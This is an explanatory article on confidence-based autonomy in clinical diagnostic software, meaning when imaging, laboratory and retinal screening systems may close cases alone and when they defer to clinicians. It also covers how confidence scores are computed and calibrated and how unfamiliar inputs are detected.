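# Confidence-based autonomy in clinical AI: when a diagnostic system may act alone and when it must hand over

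## What it means for autonomy to depend on confidence

Confidence-based autonomy is a way of designing diagnostic software so that it may act alone only in cases where it is confident enough. The software gives each case a confidence score, which estimates how likely its output is to be right, and compares that score with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the software may finish the case without a clinician looking at it; otherwise, a clinician takes over. Most working examples come from medical imaging, where hospitals and screening programmes produce large numbers of normal images and employ too few radiologists to interpret them.

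ChestLink, Oxipit's program for adult chest X-rays, acts alone only when it finds nothing abnormal and its confidence is high. It then writes a final, normal report, files it in the hospital's information system and takes the study off the radiologist's list. Every other X-ray stays on the list, and a radiologist reads it in the usual way. Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights* gives only two possible outputs: healthy with high confidence, or unable to rule out disease with high confidence. An X-ray with an obvious tumour gets the second output, and so does one with a faint shadow that turns out to be nothing. In *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, Oxipit expects radiologists to find nothing wrong in most of the doubtful cases they receive.

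The X-ray that ChestLink reported belongs to the autonomous stream, the cases a system closes without a clinician looking at them. The other X-ray belongs to the review stream, and passing it to the radiologist is called deferral. Coverage is the share of all cases in the autonomous stream. Letting a model answer only when a score passes a threshold is a general method that machine-learning researchers call selective prediction or selective classification.

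### The ladder of actions

Closing a case alone is the most a diagnostic system can do with it, and there are several lesser permissions below that.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the system may analyse the image, but no clinician sees the result. Hospitals use this setting for silent trials, in which the software runs on live cases without affecting care. At the next level, the system advises by marking a suspicious region or displaying a score, but a clinician still reads the case and decides.

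Next, the system can reorder the worklist so that a radiologist reads the suspicious scans sooner. A mistake here only delays a reading, because someone eventually reads every scan. Under US regulation, triage software cannot replace that reading. The rule in the Federal Register (2020) says ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases", and according to the text at FindLaw, the device does not remove cases from a reading queue.

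At a higher level of autonomy, the system can reduce two human readers to one. This matters mainly in breast screening, where European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, includes designs in which the software's triage determines how many people, if any, read an examination. One person still reads most cases. At the highest level, no one reads the case. ChestLink is allowed to work this way in Europe for chest X-rays, and in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification to do so for clearly normal mammograms in organised screening. Every other mammogram still goes to at least one radiologist, according to VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), an investor's copy of the company's press release.

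Confidence can move a case up or down this ladder. Sectra, the medical-imaging company that now owns ChestLink, says in *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* that the current version signs off confirmed normal studies and sends all others to the worklist in order of priority, with its findings marked on the image. A mammography design by Leibig and colleagues changes level within a single case. According to *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025), the software reports cases by itself when it is confident they are normal. It shows the radiologist nothing about the others unless the radiologist misses a lesion about which the software is confident, in which case it displays a warning.

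IDx-DR, by contrast, screens photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes without needing a clinician to interpret them. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that, if the images are good enough, the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months. The quality check rejects bad images, but the system acts alone on every acceptable one, whether the retina is borderline or obviously healthy.

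Most published scales of autonomy suit IDx-DR better than ChestLink, because they give the whole product a single grade. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's guide to describing AI services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, and divides the autonomous category into three levels. At level I, a physician must accept or reject the software's recommendation. At level III, the software starts treatment or further tests on its own and continues unless a physician steps in. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) similarly describes a scale from assisted through cooperative to fully autonomous operation. A single grade fits ChestLink poorly because it automates only some X-rays. Oxipit says it can automate up to 30% of daily X-rays, which leaves at least 70% with a radiologist.

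Authority can also widen over time. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes "graduated authority", under which a system starts by raising flags and is given more authority as evidence of its reliability accumulates. Graduated authority depends on the system's record, while a confidence threshold applies to each patient's scan, and a hospital can use both. Oxipit recommends that a site first run ChestLink on old X-rays, then let it write preliminary reports under supervision, and finally switch on autonomous reporting, which still covers only X-rays that ChestLink classifies as normal with high confidence.

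The word "autonomy" is itself open to dispute. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which is about software that prescribes drugs, argues that a system obliged to abstain when unsure is more like a heavily supervised support tool than an autonomous agent. That is a fair description of the whole system, but nobody supervises the cases it handles alone. The paper itself stresses that the confidence estimate is then the only thing that determines whether a clinician gets involved. Most of the 136 US prescribers in its survey would not permit autonomous prescribing without such a confidence check.

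### Four statistics and a table

Four standard measures describe how well such a system sorts patients. Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System clears the case as normal | 3 | 360 | 363 |
| System passes the case to a clinician | 97 | 540 | 637 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system does not clear, here 97 of 100 (97%). Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, here 360 of 900 (40%). Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are healthy, here 360 of 363 (99.2%). Coverage is 363 of 1,000 patients (36.3%).

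The three wrongly cleared patients are 3% of those with disease, 0.8% of those cleared and 0.3% of all patients. A vendor could report any of these as the miss rate, so the figure means little without its denominator. Oxipit, for instance, defines ChestLink's "accuracy" as the probability that the software classifies a study as normal while it contains significant findings. It is unclear from this definition which group of patients to divide by.

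Negative predictive value needs the most care because it changes with prevalence even when the software does not. If half of the 1,000 patients have disease, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system clears 200 healthy patients and 15 sick ones, and the value drops to 93%. If only 1% have disease, even a program that cleared patients at random would be right about 99% of those it cleared.

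Real data show the same effect. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) tabulates results from eleven studies. In a Danish hospital sample, 72% of patients had abnormal X-rays; the software's sensitivity was 99.1%, and its negative predictive value works out at 92%. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, only 1.5% of X-rays were abnormal; the software's sensitivity was lower, at 96.2%, but its negative predictive value was 99.9%. The less sensitive system had the higher negative predictive value because far fewer of the people it screened had abnormal X-rays. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, concludes that clinicians should not rule out significant disease on a negative AI result alone, because negative predictive value depends on how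 common disease is and because AI performs worse on subtle abnormalities. ChestLink's autonomous mode rules out disease on a negative AI result alone.

### Probability of disease and confidence in the answer

Two different numbers go by the name of a system's "score". One is the probability that the patient has the disease. The other is the probability that the system's answer is right. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, use a common definition of the second: confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any of the possible answers. If there are only two answers and *p* is the probability of disease, then

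confidence = max(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If a model estimates a patient's probability of disease as *p* = 0.02, it outputs "normal" with confidence 0.98. If it estimates *p* = 0.97, it outputs "disease" with confidence 0.97. The confidence is almost the same for both patients, although their risks are very different. Confidence is lowest at *p* = 0.5. A rule that lets the software act whenever confidence exceeds 0.95 would therefore let it close the cases of both apparently healthy and apparently sick patients, while a rule that lets it act whenever *p* is below 0.05 would let it close only those of the apparently healthy.

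When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a model's confidence in its first choice can differ even more from the probability of disease. Suppose a model for skin lesions assigns a probability of 0.55 to one cancer, 0.44 to another and 0.01 to a harmless mole. Its confidence in its first choice is only 0.55, but the total probability of cancer is 0.99. A clinician who took the low confidence to mean that the lesion was probably harmless would make a serious mistake.

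Confidence can also mislead when a disease is rare. In a screening programme where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a mammogram with *p* = 0.03 is a "97% confident normal", yet the woman's risk is six times the average. A 97% threshold is very loose in this setting, because a model that ignored the image and assigned everybody the average risk would be 99.5% confident that each woman was normal. All of this relies on the model's probabilities, which is safe only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of predictions given a probability of 0.9 are correct.

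### Why most systems act alone only on "normal"

A system could in principle close a case whenever it is confident, whether the result is normal or abnormal. CoDoc, a method by Dvijotham and colleagues, relies on the software for both kinds of confident result. Jia and colleagues object that some decisions have more serious consequences than others, and that some need a person however confident the software is. In their own design, which sends each case to the software, the clinician or both, a confident abnormal result still goes to a clinician. ChestLink and Vara's system also close only normal cases.

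One reason to automate the reporting of normal scans is that they are so common. Oxipit estimates that up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may show no abnormality, and Vara puts the share of normal mammograms at around 97%, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Abnormal reports are also harder to automate because they have to name a finding and weigh its importance. Radiologists often disagree about subtle findings and draw on a medical history that the software does not see. Oxipit says it restricts ChestLink to X-rays that would look normal to any radiologist.

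The restriction has a drawback, because a wrong "normal" is the hardest error to notice. If the software wrongly flags a healthy patient, a clinician opens the scan and finds nothing. But when it wrongly clears a sick patient, the scan leaves the worklist and nobody has a reason to open it again, so the mistake surfaces only if the patient gets worse or has another test. *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, illustrates an example from the Danish study. A 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness had very faint signs of pneumonia on his X-ray. The software classified the image as normal, and so did the hospital's own radiology report. A CT scan five hours later showed the disease. This was the only critical finding the software missed in 1,529 patients, and since the hospital's report missed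 it too, the case hardly shows that the software was worse than ordinary care. But the error came to light through a later test, which most people with a normal report never have.

### The basic safety argument

The argument for confidence-based autonomy is short. Errors gather among the uncertain cases, so human attention should gather there too. Konuk and colleagues put it in a form that can be measured. Let τ be the coverage. The error rate of software and clinicians together is

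*R*(τ) = *R*ₘ(τ) + *R*ₕ(τ),

where *R*ₘ counts the software's errors on the cases it keeps and *R*ₕ the clinicians' errors on the cases they receive, both as a share of all cases.

Suppose the software alone would get 100 of 1,000 scans wrong, 10 among the 700 with the highest confidence and 90 among the other 300. Doctors alone would get 80 wrong, 20 in the confident group and 60 in the uncertain one. If the software keeps the 700 and doctors read the 300, the total is 10 + 60 = 70 errors, fewer than either would make alone, and the doctors read less than a third of the scans. But if the doctors would have made only 5 errors among the 700, they would make 65 in total by reading everything. The split would then save them time but lead to five more errors.

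Konuk and colleagues tested the idea on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors assessing each examination. Doctors also did worse on the cases where the model was uncertain, but their error rate rose less steeply than the model's, so below a certain confidence they did better than the model. With a well-chosen threshold, the combination did better than either doctors or the model alone, and sending more cases to doctors beyond that threshold made the results worse. These are the best results from a simulation on existing assessments, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold tuned on one set of images may not carry over to new ones.

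For the argument to hold in a clinic, several things have to be true:

- The score puts cases in roughly the right order, so that wrong answers are rare above the threshold. A model that is often confidently wrong defeats the design.
- The score keeps its meaning where the software is in use. Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tuned on and the cases it now meets, can break that link.
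- Clinicians do better than the software on the cases it defers. Many of those are hard for people as well.
- Clinicians read the review stream as well as they would have read those cases in an ordinary day's work. A pile with fewer normal scans may change how they read, and so may automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong.
- The threshold reflects the harm that different errors do. A simple error count gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up scan.
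- Somebody finds enough of the errors in the autonomous stream to notice when the score stops working.

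## Fixed rules that decide which cases need a clinician

Hospitals let software close cases alone long before scans came with confidence scores. In clinical laboratories, software sends a blood result straight to the ward if it meets every condition on a written list, and otherwise holds it for a specialist to check. Laboratories call this autoverification, and the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute published a guideline on it in 2006. The rules test for known signs of trouble and do not estimate how likely a result is to be right.

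### Blood results released unread

Çinpolat (2026), in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time*, sets out the rules of a university hospital laboratory in Çanakkale, Turkey, that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software releases a result only if all of these conditions hold:

- The analyser's control samples, whose values the laboratory already knows, came out right.
- The analyser raised no warning about clots, reagents or carry-over from the previous sample.
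- Burst blood cells, bile pigment or fat have not discoloured the serum enough to disturb the measurement.
- The result lies within set limits. For most tests, these are the normal range, widened by the measurement error that the laboratory tolerates.
- The result is not so extreme that the laboratory must warn the ward at once.
- It has not changed too much since the patient's last test.
- It fits the patient's other results. Direct bilirubin, for example, cannot exceed total bilirubin, of which it is a part. Potassium above 7 mmol/L together with low calcium suggests that an additive from another tube got into the sample.

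The limit on change comes from a formula:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *W*²)

Here *A* is the analyser's own variation and *W* is the ordinary variation within one person, both as percentages. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and √2 accounts for variation in both the old and new results. If *A* is 3% and *W* is 4%, the limit is about 14%. In Çanakkale the limit ranges from 5% for sodium to 102.5% for direct bilirubin. The check requires an earlier result from the past 90 days, so it does not protect new patients.

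The limits on the result itself depend partly on judgement. For thyroid tests, *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* calculated the ranges containing 90%, 95% and 99% of patients' results from six years, then set the limits with endocrinologists.

In Çanakkale the software released 71% of individual results but only 21% of tubes. The laboratory reports all the tests from a tube together, so one held result delays the whole report. The normal range for a test usually covers 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person who has 20 independent tests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one result outside the normal range. The effect is smaller for blood-clotting tests. In *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays*, each of four tests passed about 93% of the time, but only 79% of the 83,699 samples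 passed all four.

These percentages measure coverage, not how many of the released results were wrong. Çinpolat could not calculate that error rate because nobody compared the software's decision with a specialist's for every sample. Specialists' decisions are not a firm standard either. Çinpolat cites *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Gül, Ozcan and colleagues, 2022), in which agreement between the rules and seven human reviewers was only minimal to moderate.

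### Cervical smears archived unread

Autoverification checks a measurement, whereas machines in cervical screening went further and assessed the specimen itself. The AutoPap system, later sold as FocalPoint, won US approval for primary screening in 1998, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. It ranked slides by how likely they were to contain abnormal cells and marked the least suspicious, up to 25% of the total, as needing no further review. A laboratory could report those slides as negative and archive them without anyone examining them. The ranking was based on a score, but written rules capped the share of unread slides, sent technical failures back to staff and excluded slides the laboratory had labelled high risk.

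The best audit of the unread slides comes from a randomised trial in Greater Manchester, which Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) report in *MAVARIC*. People also read every slide in the relevant part of the trial by ordinary microscopy, which made it possible to count the cases the machine would have missed. The machine marked 4,569 of about 20,900 slides (22%) for archiving. Doctors eventually found cancer, or precancer serious enough to treat, in 321 women, 10 of whom had slides in the archive group. That is 3.1% of the women with disease and 0.2% of the archived slides. Random selection would have put about 70 of the 321 women in that group.

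Among routine screening samples, the archive group contained 2 of 222 cases, or 0.9%. Two cases are too few to estimate the share precisely, and the true figure could be around 3%. The trial also counted only detected disease, and women whose slides looked normal to everyone usually had no further examination.

Laboratories often take a quick second look at negative slides as a safeguard. In this trial, the quick look caught none of the four worst errors, which were archived slides from women with the most advanced grade of precancer or with cancer. In an older audit by Bulgaresi and colleagues, summarised by Kitchener and colleagues, staff rechecked 24,503 slides marked for archiving and found 31 that looked suspicious. The audit reported a negative predictive value of 99.99%, although only about half of the women asked to return for a repeat smear did so.

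Kitchener and colleagues still advised against automation because, overall, assisted reading found 8% fewer cases of treatable disease than ordinary reading did. For slides that were not archived, the machines picked out small areas for a person to examine, and the researchers attributed most of the misses to people overlooking abnormal cells in those areas. They thought the archiving function reliable enough to deserve further consideration on its own.

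Newer systems do not use it everywhere. The US regulator, the FDA, says cytologists and pathologists should interpret the images from Genius, a current cervical AI system. In Britain, the national screening committee is still gathering evidence on digital cytology, according to the IBMS, the professional body for biomedical scientists.

In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, which covered 700,000 women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the software's normal results. Much of that agreement is due to the rarity of disease in screening.

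### Quality checks in retinal screening

Systems that screen for diabetic eye disease, such as IDx-DR, apply an image-quality rule before running the diagnostic model. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025) tested IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, without using drops to widen their pupils. Ophthalmologists also examined every patient. The software rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 had too few images or none.

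Poschkamp and colleagues report that the software's sensitivity to more than mild disease was 90.2% among patients with usable images and 52.7% among all patients. Of the 313 patients with such disease, the software flagged 165, missed 18 and gave no result for 130. If the clinic sends everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist, only the 18 missed patients go without a referral, or 5.8% of the 313. If it tells them to come back next year instead, 148 patients with the disease go without a referral. Under the safer rule, 900 of all 1,716 patients still need to see an ophthalmologist.

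A second program, RetCAD, scored every available image, including those its own quality check flagged as unsuitable. At the manufacturer's threshold, it missed 80 patients with more than mild disease but referred only 369. At a much lower threshold, it missed two severe cases, the same number as IDx-DR, and referred 766. A low threshold can therefore keep misses down without a strict quality check, although Poschkamp and colleagues chose that threshold using the same patients they tested it on, which makes the result look better than it should.

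Some image-quality checks miss most of the images that people cannot grade. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026), staff at ten Danish general practices photographed patients' eyes. The software rejected none of the images, but specialists judged 68 of them (18.6%) too poor to grade. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that human graders in Indian public clinics could not assess 50 of 686 eyes, and that the software's check caught only 8% of those 50. It missed all 21 that were clouded by cataract.

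A high acceptance rate can mean good photographs or a lax quality check, so it is hard to interpret unless experts have judged the same images. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that 99.8% of 1,996 images from an established Spanish service were gradable, and ophthalmologists there had also assessed image quality. AEYE Health's press release *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports usable images for 99% of patients in the company's own trials.

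What happens after an image is rejected matters as much as the quality check itself. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 10% had retinopathy and 28% had ungradable images again. People with ungradable images were older, 72 on average, so a rule based on image quality disproportionately sends older patients for review even if it does not use age.

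Other rules limit the software to the patients and specimens it can handle. ChestLink, for example, reports only adults' X-rays. These limits can be easy to overlook. In *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, the software did not recognise the scars of earlier laser treatment as a sign of diabetic eye disease. Once a clinic knows about this weakness, it could ask every patient about laser treatment and send those who have had it to a specialist.

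### Six factors and a colon biopsy

Jia and colleagues combine written rules of this kind with a confidence score. Each case follows one of three pathways, in which the software decides alone, a clinician decides without seeing a prediction, or a clinician sees the prediction and then decides. The rules for choosing the pathway, which they call delegation criteria, draw on six factors. They illustrate the criteria with COBIx, software that examines slides of colon and rectal tissue.

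| Factor | What the designers must settle | In the colon biopsy example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Whether the task suits delegation, and for which inputs, outputs and patients | Slides with a standard stain, from adults |
| Clinical context | What the software cannot know about the patient | Transplant history and the endoscopy report |
| Criticality of the decision | Which outputs have serious consequences | A pathologist sees every abnormal result |
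| Confidence score | Whether the score tracks reliability | Only a confident "normal" can go out alone |
| Failure modes of the AI | Where it errs even on suitable cases | Suspicion of any infection it is known to miss sends the case to a pathologist |
| Failure modes of people | Where clinicians err and the software could help | Not used, because pathologists' errors vary too much |

The designers consider the type of task first. Reading images suits delegation better than intensive care does, because it depends less on a patient's changing condition. The designers then consider the other five factors together, with no fixed order of importance.

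A biopsy would pass through the colon workflow as follows:

1. If the patient has had a transplant, or a doctor suspects graft-versus-host disease, a pathologist takes the case. This complication is so rare that COBIx has not learned to detect it.
2. A quality check removes blurred or folded slides, slides with too little tissue, and tissue from neighbouring parts of the gut. These also go to a pathologist.
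3. COBIx classes the slide as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal, which separate tumours from other disease and urgent cases from the rest. Even a small area of cancer or high-grade precancer makes the whole slide abnormal.
4. If COBIx is not confident, a pathologist reads the slide and can ask to see the prediction.
5. If it is confident that the slide is abnormal, a pathologist reads it with the prediction on view.
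6. If it is confident that the slide is normal, the software consults the endoscopy report. If the endoscopist also saw a normal bowel, the automatic report goes out. If not, a pathologist reads the slide.

The last step shows why Jia and colleagues reject confidence as the sole criterion. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and researchers disagree on how best to compute a confidence score. Even a well-calibrated score reflects only what is on the slide. If the endoscopist saw an inflamed bowel but the software classifies the tissue as healthy, the software may have missed something.

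Suppose COBIx confidently calls 1,000 biopsies normal and is wrong about five. The endoscopist saw something abnormal in four of those five patients and in 200 of the other 995. The endoscopy rule then sends 204 cases to a pathologist. The software closes 796 cases instead of 1,000, and one error gets through instead of five. The rule helps because the endoscopist examines the bowel separately, but it can't catch disease that both miss. This can happen with microscopic colitis, in which the bowel lining usually looks normal through an endoscope.

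These numbers are invented, and Jia and colleagues give no real ones. They present the workflow as a possible use of COBIx and have not tested it on patients. About 30–40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal, so the software could correctly close at most that share of cases alone, and each extra rule lowers the maximum.

### How far readable rules make a system safe

Written rules are useful to laboratories because people can read them, test them and trace a decision to its cause. In Çanakkale, each held result is labelled with the rule that stopped it. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*, about a blood test for diabetes, reports that logical rules held 14.2% of results, excessive change 1.1%, reporting limits 0.9% and analyser flags 0.3%. A laboratory that wants to release more results can use such counts to decide where to start.

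The rules in Çanakkale also had a fault. At first, the limits for electrolytes such as sodium and potassium included the usual allowance for measurement error. Unstable voltage and changes in the water supply then shifted some results, but too little to trigger the check on change, so the software kept approving them. Specialists noticed because the system was still being validated and people were reviewing results that the software would later release alone. The laboratory then removed the allowance, which was easy because staff could read the rule.

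Rules that are easy to read can still be hard to predict or explain. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination* describes a system with 359 rules for 60 tests. Anyone can read one rule, but it is much harder to foresee how all 359 will apply to an unusual patient. A simple rule may also rely on a score that is hard to explain. RetCAD marks an image as unusable if its quality score is below 25 out of 100, yet images that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average. The cut-off does not explain why the algorithm scored those images so high.

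Written rules also cannot cover conditions that nobody thought to list. Jia and colleagues can send transplant patients to a pathologist because they know COBIx has not learned to detect graft-versus-host disease. A case of an equally rare disease that they had not thought of would go to the software instead, and if the endoscopy was normal, only a low confidence score would send it to a pathologist.

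A correct rule can fail because of its inputs. The Çanakkale software often had no record of whether a patient had fasted, so it held more than half of all glucose results. It also had no access to diagnoses, so it could not apply a separate creatinine limit to patients on dialysis. Those gaps mostly caused delays, but wrong codes can also stop a warning from appearing. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which prescribing alerts misfired or failed to appear because of how hospitals had coded the way a patient takes a drug. One common cause was a list of routes by which a drug reaches the whole body that also included routes by which it does not. A rule that uses such a list may treat a skin cream like a tablet. An earlier analysis by Wright and others, quoted in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*,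 concluded that such malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' testing and monitoring do not catch them before they reach users.

Rules can also go out of date when the software around them changes. If a new version of COBIx learned to detect an infection that the old one missed, the rule for that infection would send cases to pathologists needlessly. No existing rule would cover any new weakness in the software. Jia and colleagues therefore want every update to prompt a review of the criteria. Changing the rules themselves carries a similar risk. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes a hospital that bought a cheaper set of prescribing rules. The new set covered fewer drugs and gave no warnings about duplicate prescriptions or drugs unsuited to a patient's disease, so the absence of a warning was no longer evidence that a prescription was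 free of those problems.

With more rules, the software closes very few cases on its own, even though adding them looks like the safest response. In Çanakkale, when an intensive care patient's inflammation marker stays high, each new result triggers a manual check, although nothing has changed. Çinpolat suggests a new rule to release stable abnormal results. The software could then release more results without a manual check, but it would also release a wrong result that repeats. The current system has shortened the median wait by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones, and the share of results that miss the laboratory's time target has fallen from 6.4% to 5.8%.

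## How a confidence score is computed and calibrated

A confidence score estimates how likely a diagnostic model is to be right. An analyser can measure potassium for a laboratory rule to compare with a limit, but no instrument measures this likelihood, so developers calculate the score from the model's outputs. They then check it against cases with known diagnoses and rescale it if necessary.

### From raw output to probability

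The last layer of a neural network produces one number, called a logit, for each possible diagnosis. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ₖ is the logit for diagnosis *k*. Suppose a chest X-ray gets a logit of 4 for "normal" and 0 for "abnormal". Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of "normal" is 54.6/55.6, or 0.98. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 7 and 3 would give the same answer. The softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities. It needs no extra computation, because the network calculates it anyway.

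Models that use tabular data, such as age and blood results, produce similar scores. Logistic regression calculates a logit as a weighted sum of the patient's values, and a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees.

A high probability can be badly misleading when a case is unlike the training data. Suppose a logistic model predicts disease from a single blood marker, with a logit of 0.4 × (value − 10), and the marker ranged from 0 to 20 in the training patients. At a value of 20, the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.98. If another laboratory uses different units and the value arrives as 100, the logit is 36 and the probability is almost exactly 1, higher than for any training patient. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, describe the same problem in neural networks and warn that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence.

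### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

A model can be uncertain because the case itself is ambiguous, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a faint shadow on an X-ray may be a small tumour or two overlapping blood vessels, and the image may not contain enough information to tell which. A model can also be uncertain because its training left gaps, which is called epistemic uncertainty. The colon biopsy software has this problem with graft-versus-host disease, which it has not learned to detect.

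In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in image models. More training data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. For an ambiguous X-ray, a different test such as a CT scan would help more than adding X-rays to the training set.

A standard classifier can learn to give less confident softmax outputs for ambiguous images, but *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019) explains that these outputs ignore uncertainty about the model's own parameters. Kendall and Gal found that a measure of ambiguity alone could not identify inputs from outside the training data.

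The line between ambiguity and lack of data is not always clear. Kendall and Gal count sensor noise as ambiguity, whereas *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* (Mahin and Li, 2026) groups poor image quality with lack of data. A clinician should get the case either way, but a blurred photograph should be retaken, whereas the system needs new training cases to handle an unfamiliar disease.

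### Ensembles and repeated runs

One way to find gaps in training is to train several networks and see where they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends using five networks. Each network learns from the same data but starts from different random weights and receives the cases in a different order. The ensemble then averages their probabilities to make its prediction.

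Entropy makes it possible to separate disagreement from ambiguity. For two classes,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at *p* = 0.5. The entropy of the average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies measures ambiguity, and the difference between these two figures measures disagreement.

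Suppose four networks each give one patient a 0.5 probability of disease, and give another patient 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both patients, so total uncertainty is 1 for both. For the first patient, all of it is ambiguity, because the networks agree. For the second, ambiguity is 0.29 and disagreement is 0.71, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a case.

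*Complex-Valued Unitary Representations as Classification Heads for Improved Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that an ensemble of *N* networks takes about *N* times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Gal and Ghahramani proposed avoiding the extra training by using dropout, which many developers already use. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran each case through the network many times, and used the average and spread of the results. Each run uses a slightly different network, so the spread approximates the disagreement within an ensemble.

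Test-time augmentation also runs a case repeatedly, but it flips, rotates or recolours the image instead of altering the network. It then measures how much the prediction changes. A large change suggests the prediction may be unreliable, because these alterations should not affect the diagnosis.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) timed these methods on software that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs. One ordinary run took 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 0.86 seconds for six altered copies, 2.65 for thirty dropout runs and 3.90 for five separate networks. Even the slowest method would be fast enough for most screening, so the cost of training and maintaining five networks may matter more than the wait.

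Mahin and Li use evidential learning, which needs less computation and produces an amount of evidence for each class in a single run. Strong evidence for both classes indicates ambiguity, while weak evidence for both indicates that the model has little information on which to base a classification. They report that their skin-lesion system flagged 89.5% of low-quality or ambiguous images for expert review.

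### Detectors for unfamiliar cases

A separate detector can check whether a case resembles the training data at all. A common type uses the Mahalanobis distance, an approach that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) traces to work by Lee and colleagues in 2018. Just before its last layer, a network has reduced each image to a list of numbers, its features. The detector finds the average features of each class in the training data, then measures how far a new case lies from the nearest class average:

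*d*² = min over classes *c* of (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

Here *h* is the new case's list of features, *μ*_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how features vary within classes. With a single feature, *d* is the distance in standard deviations.

Suppose normal images average 0 on that feature, abnormal images average 10, and the standard deviation is 4. An image at 5 is 1.25 standard deviations from both averages, so it is ambiguous but not unusual. An image at 30 is 5 standard deviations from the nearest average. A softmax classifier might classify it as abnormal with near certainty, because it is so far from the normal images, but the detector would flag it as unfamiliar.

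The main extra calculation is inverting Σ, which developers do once per trained model and which takes negligible computation, according to *TrustMix* (2026). Another type of detector compares each new case with its nearest neighbours in the training data, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can require a lot of computation with large datasets. A third option, the energy score, needs only the logits. *MM++* (2026) defines it as *T* log Σ exp(*z*/*T*), where Σ here means a sum over the logits *z*, and *T* is a constant. With *T* = 1, logits of 7 and 3 score 7.02 and logits of 4 and 0 score 4.02, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities.

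A detector cannot determine whether the diagnosis is right. An ordinary-looking X-ray with a subtle tumour may lie close to the average normal image. A cautious design therefore lets the software close a case only if the detector classifies the image as familiar and the confidence score is high.

| Method | What it calculates | Extra cost | Uncertainty it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Probability of the leading diagnosis | None | Ambiguity |
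| Ensemble | Average and disagreement of separate networks | Several networks to train and run | Both kinds |
| Dropout runs | Average and spread with random units off | Many runs per case | Both kinds, approximately |
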